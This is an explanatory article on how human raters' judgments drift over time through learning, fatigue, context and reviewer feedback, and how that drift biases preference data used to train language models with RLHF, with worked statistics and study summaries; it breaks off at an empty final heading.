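# How raters' judgments change with experience, fatigue and feedback

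## What is within-rater drift, and why does it matter for preference data?

Within-rater drift is a systematic change over time in how the same rater would judge the same item. A rater is anyone who labels, scores or compares items, such as a crowdworker tagging photographs or an examiner marking essays. Many machine learning systems learn from examples that people have labeled. For six months, a company might pay someone to mark several hundred chatbot answers a week as harmful or harmless. By June, that person might judge an answer differently than they would have in January, perhaps because they have worked out what the guidelines mean, got used to crude language, grown bored, or had a supervisor send back their work with corrections. A rater's tenure is how long they have worked on the task, measured in items, hours or months.

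The definition of drift excludes some similar changes. If the company replaces its raters in April, the labels may change even though no rater has drifted. If the chatbot gets ruder in April, a rater whose standards stay the same will mark more answers as harmful, and distinguishing this from drift requires a special study design. A rater who is harsher on borderline answers one day and milder the next is inconsistent, but this isn't drift because the changes have no direction.

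Rater drift has been a concern for longest in educational testing, because essays need human raters and scores have to mean the same thing from one year to the next. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, define drift as changes in scoring across occasions, such as raters becoming more lenient or more strict, and point out that it biases any comparison between the occasions. If this year's essays get lower marks than last year's, the students may have got worse or the raters may have got stricter, and it's impossible to tell which from the marks alone.

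### What can change

Severity is a rater's general tendency to give low scores, or to apply a negative label such as "harmful" readily. Discrimination is how sharply the rater's judgments separate better items from worse ones. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring*, describes both with signal detection theory, a psychological model of perception. In this model, the rater's impression of an essay's quality is a point on a line. On a four-point scale, the rater divides the line with three cuts, so an impression below the lowest cut gets a 1 and one above the highest gets a 4. Essays of the same true level leave varying impressions, so each level forms a hump of points along the line. Severity is the position of the cuts. If they all move up, every essay is less likely to get a high score. Discrimination is the distance between the humps. When the humps overlap heavily,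 the scores are noisy wherever the cuts lie.

The same picture covers changes in how a rater uses the scale. If a rater's lowest cut moves far down and their highest cut moves far up, they will hardly ever give a 1 or a 4, though their average score may not change. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, treat movement towards the middle or the ends of the scale as a separate type of drift.

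Park simulated changes in raters' severity and discrimination, and used a statistical model to sort essays into categories. Changes in severity had only a minimal effect on how accurately the model sorted the essays, while changes in discrimination mattered more. But the model estimated each rater's cuts, so it could allow for strictness. Raw scores don't have this correction, so the finding about severity may not apply to them.

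Raters can also change how much weight they give each criterion and how fast they work. Someone who compares chatbot answers may at first reward a warm tone and later care mostly about whether the facts are right, without becoming stricter or less discerning. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people who label persuasion techniques in texts, measured speed by the time between submissions, excluding gaps of under one minute or over twenty as likely skips and breaks. Speed is ambiguous evidence about judgment, since a rater may get faster because the task has become easy or because they have stopped reading closely.

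### Three clocks

"Over time" can mean at least three things: a rater's position in the current session, the total number of items they have labeled since they started, or the calendar date. People confuse the three because they advance together for most of a working day. Overnight, however, the session position resets to zero, the item count stays the same, and the date advances.

Two studies of "drift" may have measured different things, because researchers use the term differently. In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) uses "rater drift" only for a progressive departure from shared criteria within one scoring session, and calls differences between sessions "scale instability". Park uses "rater drift" for changes between test administrations. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022), a "time point" may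 be an hour, a day or a rating session.

Raters' judgments can drift within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) looked at people sorting small photographs into ten categories, such as cat and truck. It found nine who had passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. These nine were picked out because they declined, so they show that such falls happen but not how common they are. Severity can also change within a session. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, a study of clinical examinations, examiners scored the same filmed performances 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they saw them late in the sequence than when they saw them early.

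To measure drift by the number of items labeled, the natural design is to have annotators label the same texts before and after the main body of work, as in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*. Measuring drift over calendar time requires longer gaps between labelings. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on matching words between translated sentences, in which annotators agreed with their own previous answers less as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. Forgetting may explain some of that decline, since a person can still remember their answers after a week.

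*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows why it helps to separate change within a session from change between sessions. Two annotators labeled items drawn from research papers, and "annoying" was one of the labels. One annotator worked in two batches on different days. Their rate of "annoying" was flat within each batch but jumped between the batches, from 5.6% to 10.0% among items from 2026 papers. Something therefore differed between the days, since neither fatigue building up over a session nor slow learning from item to item would produce that pattern. When the rate is plotted against labeling order without separating the batches, the same jump looks like a gradual loss of patience.

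### Agreement between raters and within one rater

Researchers usually check labels by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same item the same label. Intra-rater agreement is how often one rater gives the same item the same label on two occasions. Researchers often correct both for chance with Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

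Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same ten chatbot answers in January. Ana marks answers 1 to 3 as harmful, and Ben marks answers 1 to 4. In June the company puts the ten answers back in their queues as hidden repeats, which raters aren't told they have seen before. Ana now marks answers 1 to 6 as harmful, and Ben marks 1 to 7.

| Comparison | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, January | 9 of 10 | 0.78 |
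| Ana and Ben, June | 9 of 10 | 0.78 |
| Ana in January and Ana in June | 7 of 10 | 0.44 |
| Ben in January and Ben in June | 7 of 10 | 0.44 |

A manager who tracks only the agreement between Ana and Ben sees the same good score both times, even though both raters have become much more willing to call an answer harmful. An answer like number 5 gets the opposite label depending on the month it arrives.

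Abercrombie and colleagues sort labeling tasks by whether agreement between raters and agreement within raters are high or low. They did not expect to see high agreement between raters with low agreement within them often, and they attribute it mostly to chance or systematic error, except when a whole population's values shift over a longer period. Raters in one workplace may be a smaller version of that exception, since they share guidelines, supervisors and a stream of items. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who work under the same conditions could shift together, though they note that nobody has directly measured this kind of correlation among raters.

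Part of the difficulty is that few researchers check for drift. Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 reported intra-rater agreement. In their own experiment, 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. The workers gave the same label as before 74.2% of the time, compared with 66.7% agreement between different people. The experiment used items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items.

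Low intra-rater agreement does not by itself show drift. In the study of "annoying" labels, one annotator changed 19 of 80 hidden repeats, but only three changes went into "annoying" and four went out of it, which is wavering rather than a trend. Agreement can also differ between parts of one task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each segment, three times per myth, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the segments began, and between 0.17 and 0.29 for their names. The expert had written the labeling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the disagreement. The study covers only one reader and unusual texts, but it shows that a person can divide a text fairly consistently and still change their mind about what to call the segments.

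### How preference labels train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgments of their output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference data by having raters read a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one, and use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

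RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, alongside methods that reward a model for answers a program can check. Lambert says preference training is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These qualities have no answer key, so nobody can detect a rater's drift simply by marking their work.

The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt,

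p(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. To fit r, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, developers look for the scores that maximize the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded choices.

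The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a rater who becomes stricter and takes the same amount off both answers still makes the same choice. Changes in severity, which the testing literature has studied most, therefore do little harm when raters only compare answers, but they matter when raters also give scores or mark answers as harmful. A loss of discrimination does affect comparisons, moving every probability towards 0.5. A change in how the rater weighs the criteria is worse, because it can reverse the choice.

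The score r(y) in the formula also depends on the answer and the prompt but not on when the rater judged the answer, so the standard fit treats a choice from the first morning and one from the sixth month as two noisy readings of the same stable target. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adds a time index, writing the score as r(x, a, t) for prompt x, answer a and time t. Son and colleagues observe that without this index, real changes in preference look like label noise, and old labels count as much as new ones. The same holds for newer methods that skip the separate reward model. Son and colleagues were mainly concerned with changes in society and in available information, but the same algebra applies to a single rater whose preferences change.

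Suppose such a rater prefers detailed answers to brief ones in 50% of pairs in the first half of the work and in 70% in the second half. The detailed answers' lead in score is then 0 in the first half and about 0.85 in the second. A single r fitted to all the labels gives 60%, a lead of about 0.41, which doesn't match the rater's preferences in either half.

Whether drift matters depends on how the changes add up across many raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that if the changes are independent and centered on a stable preference, they act like extra noise that more data will dilute, whereas a persistent shift in one direction survives averaging. They offer this as a hypothesis, and there is little data to test it. Preference datasets often include timestamps, but they do not reliably identify the rater and usually omit breaks, workload and what the rater saw before, so an outsider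 can seldom reconstruct the three clocks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) does at least provide evidence of instability, reporting that some raters in PRISM, a public preference dataset, scored the identical prompt and answer differently on different occasions.

### Four sources of change

Four processes could change a rater's judgments. Raters learn from the work, which may make them better at telling answers apart or change what they look for. They tire, mostly over the course of a session, and may recover with rest. The items they have already seen affect how they judge the next one, so a mediocre answer may seem good after several bad ones. Reviewers also send back corrections on particular dates, and these may shift a rater's judgments abruptly.

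Practice and fatigue can push a rater's accuracy in opposite directions at the same time. A new rater in a long first session gains practice and loses concentration with every item, and if the two effects are about equal, their accuracy will look flat throughout. After a night's sleep, the fatigue is gone but the practice remains, so the rater may start the second day noticeably more accurate than they ended the first.

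## How can a change in the rater be told apart from a change in the items?

Suppose a company's raters marked 30% of chatbot answers as harmful in January and 20% in June. The raters may have become more lenient, but the drop could also have happened because the chatbot improved, the company told raters in March to stop counting violence in fiction, or the strictest raters quit.

When raters leave, the group's overall figures can change a lot. Suppose ten raters share the work equally, and five mark 40% of answers as harmful while the other five mark 20%. Together they mark 30%. If the five stricter raters leave, the figure falls to 20%, even though the remaining raters haven't changed how they judge. Similarly, people who do a task badly may quit early, so long-serving crowdworkers can look more accurate than beginners even if no individual improves.

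New annotators have the same effect. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), annotators worked in rounds, marking whether each item contained stigma. They gave the same answer 66% of the time over all rounds, but only 39% in the third. A new annotator had joined for that round and marked 66.7% of items as stigmatizing, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Someone who plotted agreement by round without checking who the annotators were could easily have mistaken the drop for fatigue or drift.

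### Designs that hold the items constant

If all the items exist at the start, the organisers can shuffle them. When a rater works through 1,000 answers in random order, the first 200 and the last 200 will contain about the same share of harmful ones, so a large difference in the rater's labels must have some other cause. The difference has to be large because, with 200 answers at each end and about 20% of them labelled harmful, chance alone will often produce a gap of four percentage points and occasionally one of eight.

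Shuffling is harder when the items arrive over time. Developers often collect preferences on answers from the newest version of a model, as Meta did in weekly batches for Llama 2, so the later answers don't exist yet when raters judge the earlier ones.

Organisers can tell the two apart with gold items, whose labels they have settled in advance. If a rater labels 95% of gold items correctly in January and 85% in June, a change in the chatbot can't explain the fall, provided the two sets are equally hard. Organisers can ensure this by drawing both at random from one pool. A rater who lets more and more harmful gold answers through is becoming lenient, whereas one who also flags more harmless answers has probably stopped paying attention. But because gold items need a right answer, organisers will tend to pick clear cases, and a rater could still get those right after their judgments of borderline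 answers had changed considerably.

Hidden repeats give a rater the same item twice without telling them. If the two labels differ, neither a change in the items nor a change in staff can be the cause. The method doesn't require a right answer. But raters sometimes remember their first label, which makes them look more consistent than they are, and they also change some labels for no lasting reason.

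If every rater labels the same fixed set of items early and again late, as in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, the organisers can also see whether the raters' judgments have shifted in the same direction, as Ana's and Ben's did. But some raters will have left before the second round. A fair comparison uses only the early and late labels of those who stayed, so the organisers learn nothing from it about those who left.

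None of these designs accounts for a change in the guidelines. If the company stops counting fictional violence in March, a rater who follows instructions will change their labels on gold items and repeats as well. A dated record of every guideline change lets an analyst check whether the labels shifted at the same time. A stronger approach is to give half the raters the new guidelines a month before the others, because the raters still using the old version show what would have happened without the change.

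### Why the balance of changes matters

Suppose a rater relabels 100 old answers without knowing they have labeled them before. Twelve go from "harmful" to "not harmful", four go the other way, and 84 keep their label, so the share marked harmful falls by 8 percentage points. The rater may have become more lenient, or may have been inconsistent on 16 difficult answers.

Suppose a rater wavers on a borderline answer, with a 70% chance of calling it harmful on any given day. The chance that they call it harmful the first time and not harmful the second is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%. The chance of the reverse is also 21%. The two chances are equal whatever the probability of calling the answer harmful, so a rater who wavers without drifting will make about as many changes in one direction as in the other, however many changes they make.

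McNemar's test uses this fact. The analyst sets aside the 84 unchanged labels and treats the 16 changes as tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is 2,517/65,536, or 3.8%. A 12-to-4 split in the opposite direction would be just as surprising, so the analyst doubles that probability to get a p-value of about 0.08. A rater who wasn't drifting would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in thirteen. By the usual 5% standard, that isn't enough to conclude that the rater has drifted.

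Relabeling more items would help. If the rater relabels 200 answers, changing 24 from harmful to not harmful and 8 the other way, the share marked harmful again falls by 8 points, but the p-value is now about 0.007, so luck is a poor explanation.

The number of changes can be a misleading guide. These three raters each relabel 100 answers, and for each of them the share marked harmful falls by 8 points:

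| To "not harmful" | To "harmful" | Labels kept | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 92 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 84 | 0.08 |
| 28 | 20 | 52 | 0.31 |

The third rater contradicts themselves on nearly half the answers, which is a serious problem for the company, but there is little evidence that they have drifted. The first rater is the most consistent of the three and the only one who has clearly become more lenient. A manager who looked only at intra-rater agreement would wrongly pick out the third rater as the one who had drifted.

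The repeats should be a random sample of everything the rater has labeled. If the company rechecks only answers that the rater originally called harmful, every change will be towards "not harmful", and ordinary wavering will look like growing leniency. The test also measures only the overall balance of changes, so it can miss a rater who has become stricter about insults and laxer about medical advice. Counting the changes separately for each kind of answer can reveal this, if there are enough of them.

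### A check on two annotators

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of "annoying" labels, included a check of this kind in October 2026. Two annotators each labeled the same 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers, in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 items from early in each annotator's queue came back later under new identifiers, so each person had 80 hidden repeats in total.

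The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, which gives a McNemar p-value of 1. The second kept the same label on 67 repeats, and changed two labels to "annoying" and none from it, which gives a p-value of 0.5. Many of both annotators' other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

The second result is less reassuring than it looks. With only two changes, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, even if both are in the same direction. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six changes, even if all are in the same direction. The annotators used "annoying" for only about one in ten items from 2026 papers, so few of the 80 repeated items were likely to gain or lose the label. To detect drift in a rare label, a company needs many more repeats or a sample with more items likely to receive that label.

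The researchers also divided each annotator's items into fifths by labeling order and compared how often "annoying" was used in each. The first annotator's rates were 6%, 11%, 10%, 12% and 8%, roughly flat after the first fifth. The second annotator's rates were 5%, 6%, 8%, 6% and 9%, a rise that came from the jump between batches already described. The hidden repeats could not show whether the annotator or the items caused that jump, because each item was repeated only within its own batch. Repeating some first-batch items in the second batch would have tested this directly.

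Both annotators labeled the same items, which provides some indirect evidence. The first annotator's rate for 2026 papers was 11.5% in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. If the second batch had contained more annoying writing, that rate should have risen too, so a change in the second annotator seems more likely. But the two seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, and the second batch may have had more of what bothered only the second annotator. The annotators also co-wrote the paper and labeled the second batch after the team had analyzed the first, which may have affected what they noticed.

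The first annotator reported finding the phrase more and more annoying as the work went on, but their labels showed no steady rise across the 1,000 items. A rater's sense of having changed is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring the change. The first annotator's impression may still have been partly right. In a separate set of items labeled later, the first annotator called 17.9% of uses from 2026 papers annoying, while the second called 5.0% annoying. Because these items were new, it's impossible to say how much of either annotator's change was drift.

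### Longer gaps between labelings

Repeats within one batch can only catch changes that happen quickly, and they give raters little time to forget their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed 56 computational linguistics papers that reported intra-rater agreement. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out the time between labelings. In most of the others, raters relabeled the items in the same session.

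Two of the papers they reviewed deliberately varied the gap between repeated ratings. One was the word-matching study already mentioned. In the other, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people repeat ratings after a few minutes to a few days, and also found more inconsistency at longer gaps.

In Abercrombie and colleagues' own two-week experiment, consistency varied with the task. Crowdworkers gave the same label as before on 80.5% of items when deciding what a pronoun or similar expression referred to, 74.4% when deciding whether a text was offensive, 72.6% when judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 69.2% when labeling sentiment as positive or negative. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had earlier found similar agreement for hate speech labels over a comparable gap. These experiments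 show how consistent people are after about two weeks, but the evidence that consistency declines as the gap grows comes from the two older studies.

The decline could come from forgetting, which exposes more of a rater's natural inconsistency, or from a gradual change in standards. Percentage agreement can't separate the two because it counts changes without recording their direction. Forgetting should produce about as many harsher ratings as more lenient ones, while a drift in severity should produce more of one than the other. Dropout may also have affected the results, since 16 of the 30 people who began the 2025 experiment completed both rounds of all four tasks, and they may have been more careful than those who didn't.

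Agreement can stay high over a long gap. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a collection of medieval Latin documents whose grammar was marked by a single expert. The documents are full of stock phrases, so the expert met identical strings of words again weeks or months later without anyone planning the repeats. With no record of the earlier decisions, the expert assigned the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and linked each word to the same grammatical head every time. The paper treats these figures as an upper bound, because stock phrases are the easiest to mark consistently. Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers had disputed items, so the difference between 99% and their 74% probably has more to do with the tasks and the choice of items than with the length of the gap.

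### Estimating severity from ordinary scores

Repeats are expensive because the company pays twice to label the same item. If several raters score some of the same items, an analyst can instead estimate each rater's severity from the ordinary scores. The standard tool for this in educational testing is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989.

Suppose raters score essays from 1 to K. In the version of the model that Uto uses for a single essay task, the probability that rater r gives essay j a score of k is

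P_jrk = exp[Σ_{m=1..k} D(θ_j − β_r − d_m)] / Σ_{l=1..K} exp[Σ_{m=1..l} D(θ_j − β_r − d_m)].

Here θ_j is the ability of the student who wrote the essay, β_r is the rater's severity, and d_m is the difficulty of getting from a score of m − 1 to a score of m. The scaling constant D is 1.7. The sum in the numerator runs over the steps needed to reach a score of k, and the denominator makes the probabilities of all the scores add up to 1.

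The formula becomes simpler when comparing neighboring scores. Dividing the probability of k by the probability of k − 1 cancels everything except the last step, leaving

ln(P_jrk / P_jr(k−1)) = D(θ_j − β_r − d_k).

If the right-hand side is zero, the rater is equally likely to give either score. Suppose this is true of an essay for scores 3 and 4, and the rater's severity then rises by 0.5. This rise multiplies the odds of a 4 against a 3 by exp(−1.7 × 0.5), or about 0.43. If the rater gives one of those two scores, the chance that it is a 4 falls from 50% to 30%.

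This basic model assumes that severity never changes. Adding a term for each period relaxes this assumption, but it captures only the average change across all raters and can't show who changed. To track each rater's changes, the analyst replaces β_r with β_rt, the severity of rater r in period t.

Separate estimates can be unreliable because each one depends on the scores from a single period. A rater who works for 40 weeks needs 40 weekly estimates, and a week with few scores will give a poor one. The estimates will vary from week to week even if the rater is steady.

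Uto deals with this by assuming that severity usually stays close to where it was in the previous period. In symbols,

β_rt ~ N(β_r,t−1, σ_r),

so each period's severity comes from a normal distribution centered on the previous period's value, with a standard deviation of σ_r. This is a Markov process, meaning that the next value depends on the past only through the current value. Scores from neighboring periods then help to pin down each estimate. Each rater also has their own σ_r, which serves as a summary of how much they drift. It is close to zero for a steady rater and larger for one whose severity moves a lot.

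Uto tested the idea on simulated scores in which 60% of raters were fairly stable and the rest tended to drift more. The table gives the typical error in the severity estimates, on a scale where raters' starting severities have a standard deviation of 1.

| Raters scoring each essay | Separate estimates | Markov version |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (5 or 10) | 0.244 | 0.165 |
| Three | 0.336 | 0.247 |
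| Two | 0.401 | 0.277 |

The Markov version reduced the error by a quarter to a third, and the absolute gain was largest when only two raters scored each essay. The estimates of students' ability hardly improved. With two raters, their typical error fell from 0.569 to 0.552. The method is therefore more useful for monitoring raters than for correcting marks. The simulation favored the method because Uto generated the scores from the same Markov model.

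A test with real people avoids that problem. Ten raters scored 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days, a quarter of the essays each day, with the order shuffled separately for each rater. Uto then recruited five more raters and told three of them to drift. One of the three was told to become stricter every day, and the model estimated this rater's severity at −1.19, −1.06, 0.08 and 0.32 on the four days. By the formula above, a rise of 1.51 cuts the odds of the higher of two neighboring scores to about a thirteenth of their earlier value. The severity of most of the ten ordinary raters barely changed, though one went from −0.58 to −0.94 and back to −0.56. The Markov version also fitted these ten raters' scores better than separate estimates did, after a correction for each model's flexibility.

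The analyst has to specify in advance roughly how much drift to expect. Uto found that, when data were sparse, expecting too little smoothed out real changes, while expecting too much made steady raters appear to vary. The model also uses a single σ_r for the whole span of work. If a rater is steady for five months and then changes overnight after a reviewer's correction, the model may spread the jump over several periods, particularly if there are few scores on either side of it.

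It isn't clear that severity behaves like a Markov process over longer periods. If small changes accumulated from year to year, a rater's severity should be closer to last year's than to that of four years ago. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, estimated the severity of examiners in Slovenia's school-leaving examination in each of five years. The correlation between examiners' severity in 2010 and 2011 was 0.55, and between 2010 and 2014 it was 0.53. The lowest correlation, 0.37, was between two neighboring years. These examiners seem to have had fairly stable individual levels of severity, with some variation around them. For raters like that, a model that pulls each estimate towards the rater's own long-run average might work better than one that pulls it towards the previous period's estimate.

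A rater's severity cancels out when the rater chooses between two answers. To track drift in comparisons, an analyst would have to let something else vary by rater and period, such as the weight the rater gives to an answer's length.

### What has to link the raters

All of these models need overlap between raters. If each rater scores a separate pile of essays and one pile gets low marks, the essays may be worse or the rater may be stricter. Zupanc and Štrumbelj point out that at least some essays must have scores from two or more raters before a model can separate these two explanations.

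The overlap between raters can be quite small. Raters 1 and 2 might score the first essay, raters 2 and 3 the second, raters 3 and 4 the third, and so on. Raters 1 and 4 never score the same essay, but an analyst can compare them through raters 2 and 3. Uto's simulations with two or three raters per essay used such chains. They require much less scoring than having every rater score every essay, but the estimates are less accurate.

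Detecting drift requires links between periods as well as between raters. Suppose new essays arrive each month, and two raters score every essay in the month it arrives. In June, all the raters become stricter by the same amount c. The formula contains only the difference θ_j − β_rt, so adding c to every rater's severity in June has the same effect on the scores as subtracting c from the ability of every student whose essay arrived in June. However many June scores there are, they can't be used to tell which happened. The model will still produce an answer, but the answer will come from its assumptions, such as that students are equally able every month.

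Zupanc and Štrumbelj found no discernible drift as raters gained years of experience. They had data on 38,910 essays, and nearly all of the 221 raters' work overlapped with someone else's. But students wrote about a different topic each year, and the model required the raters' biases to add up to zero. If every rater had become two points stricter in 2012, the model would have estimated that the 2012 essays were two points worse. The study can show that individual raters did not move far relative to their colleagues, but it could not have detected a change that they all shared.

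In Uto's four-day test, by contrast, each rater received the essays in a separately shuffled order, so one rater might score an essay on the first day and another might score it on the fourth. Because these shared essays linked all four days, a shift common to every rater would have been visible. A company whose items are always new can create the same kind of link by putting some of January's answers back into the queue in June.

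## What do raters learn by labeling?

Part of what new raters learn is the interface, such as where the buttons are and which keys work as shortcuts. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) notes that teaching such shortcuts reduces the average time per item. Knowing the interface may prevent a few misclicks, but otherwise it makes raters faster without changing their labels.

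Raters' labels change as they learn the guidelines. A rater who discovers in the second week that threats made by fictional characters don't count as harmful will start labeling answers that contain such threats differently. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025) describes how the team behind the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks around the world, trains new annotators with one presentation on the software and another on the codebook and the rules for including an event. The trainers don't expect new annotators to know every detail of the codebook at the start, so they have to learn much of it on the job.

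Raters also form finer categories than the guidelines give them. Someone who sorts web pages by whether they are about gardening may accept a botanical garden's page at first, then decide later that such pages don't belong. *Machine Teaching* (2017), which uses this example, calls this change concept evolution. The two judgments differ because the rater's definition of the category changed, not because either was a mistake. The pages they labeled earlier still have labels based on the old definition.

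### Why raters speed up

Raters typically speed up a lot over their first few dozen items and then settle into a fairly steady pace. Räbiger (2018) measured this in *Analyzing Crowd Workers' Learning Behavior to Obtain More Reliable Labels* with 44 computer science students in Magdeburg and Istanbul. They labeled tweets about the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, deciding whether each tweet was relevant, whether it was factual and, if it wasn't, whether it was positive or negative. The first decision on each tweet usually took 9 to 14 seconds, because it included reading the tweet, and each later decision took about 2 seconds. The tweets came in random order, so the speedup probably didn't come from easier tweets at the end.

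The early phase lasted about 20 tweets for students who had 50 to label, and about 40 for students who had 150. It is odd that the size of a job would affect how long it takes to learn. Räbiger suspects that the progress bar contributed, because it moved by 2% per tweet in the smaller set and may have encouraged closer attention. The method may also explain part of the gap between the two sets. One test compared the labeling times for the first i tweets with those for the last i to find the value of i at which the difference disappeared. In a set of 50, the two groups overlap once i passes 25, so this test could hardly have detected a longer learning phase.

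Some of the speed may have come from hurrying. The Istanbul students did the work during a lecture, and those with 150 tweets ended up labeling faster than those with 50. A few of them said they got worried when their classmates began to leave.

To test whether the labels also improved, Räbiger trained a simple program for each student to predict their label for a tweet from the labels they had given the most similarly worded tweets. Programs trained on a student's last labels predicted the student's other labels better than programs trained on the first ones, which Räbiger takes as a sign that the later labels were more reliable. But the programs were tested only on labels given after the early phase. If a student changed how they used "negative" after 20 tweets, their early labels would predict the later ones poorly, even if the early labels were more accurate.

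In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) trained and tested programs within each student's first 25 tweets, and separately within the next 25. They compared programs trained on easy tweets with programs trained on difficult ones, under 54 combinations of settings. The programs trained on easy tweets predicted better in only 13 of the 54 comparisons in the early phase, but in 36 in the later phase. The researchers suggest that early labels are so noisy that it hardly matters whether a tweet is easy. This is some evidence that beginners are less consistent, but the 54 comparisons reuse the same students and tweets, so they provide much weaker evidence than 54 separate tests would.

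A rater can also speed up because there is less to do. In *Correction as Annotation*, the study of medieval Latin documents, the expert corrected grammatical labels proposed by a program. The time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes in the first round to 0.50 in the ninth. The program improved over the same period, and the share of words the expert corrected fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. Dividing the total time by the number of corrected words gives about 29 seconds per correction in the first round and 42 in the third. So between those two rounds, the expert got through sentences faster because fewer words needed correcting. Each correction took longer, perhaps because the program had already learned to handle the easy cases.

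### Labeling the same texts before and after

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* provides more direct evidence about what happens to the labels. The 25 raters were psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents, five of each. The researchers counted the first two groups as experts. The raters looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in 1,021 AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. One person from each group labeled each dialogue and could mark several techniques in it.

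Each rater labeled 30 dialogues in the first week and 174 or 175 new ones over the next two weeks. In the final week, they labeled the original 30 again from scratch.

| Measure | First labeling | Second labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per dialogue | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Techniques marked per dialogue, experts | 2.06 | 2.29 |
| Techniques marked per dialogue, non-experts | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Agreement among experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
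| Agreement among non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Raters' certainty, on a five-level scale | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Reported workload | 50.8 | 60.6 |

Memory of the dialogues can't fully explain why the raters were faster the second time, because they also sped up during the two weeks in between, when every dialogue was new.

Raters marked almost the same number of techniques both times, 1,821 and then 1,816, but kept only about 65% of their original labels. They were most consistent on techniques with clear outward signs. For example, they kept 75% of their "Door-in-the-face" labels, for making a large request that will probably be refused and then asking for less. They kept only 41% of their "Liking" labels, for getting people to agree by being likeable. The most common change, made 15 times, was from "Liking" to "Labeling", which means telling someone what kind of person they are so that they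 will act that way. Overall, raters used "Labeling" 46% more the second time and "Liking" 25% less.

The researchers think the raters were replacing broad, intuitive labels with more specific ones. This is plausible, and it would be a good example of forming finer categories. If the raters had only been wavering, about as many labels would have changed in one direction as in the other. With 20 techniques, though, a few will show large changes by chance, and these two changes were the largest. The change is also an improvement only if the dialogues really did contain the technique called labeling, which the study couldn't check because it had no answer key.

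Agreement between raters provides only weak support. The researchers measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, and gave partial credit when two raters' lists of techniques overlapped. Across all raters, alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, a change that could easily be due to chance. The rise among experts was also small, and only two experts had labeled each dialogue.

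Even if the experts did come to agree more, labeling may not have been the reason. After the first 30 dialogues, the organisers held a calibration session to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. They didn't discuss any particular dialogue, but their answers could still have increased agreement among the experts. A comparison group that attended the session, skipped the main phase and then relabeled its first 30 dialogues would have shown how much the practice contributed.

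The raters felt they had learned something. Their ratings of their own competence rose by 0.57 standard deviations and their self-confidence by 0.39. But they found the work more demanding the second time and rated their own performance on it lower. The researchers suggest this is because people become more aware of their mistakes as they learn. Tiredness after a month of labeling could also explain it. One of the five raters interviewed afterwards said the later dialogues seemed more ambiguous and took longer.

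Raters had to list the possible consequences of giving in to the influence, and the number they listed showed the clearest difference between experts and non-experts. The experts' average rose from 2.28 the first time to 3.27 the second, while the non-experts' rose from 2.45 to 2.51. The experts seem to have noticed more the second time, or at least to have been willing to write more down.

### Did the later labels train better models?

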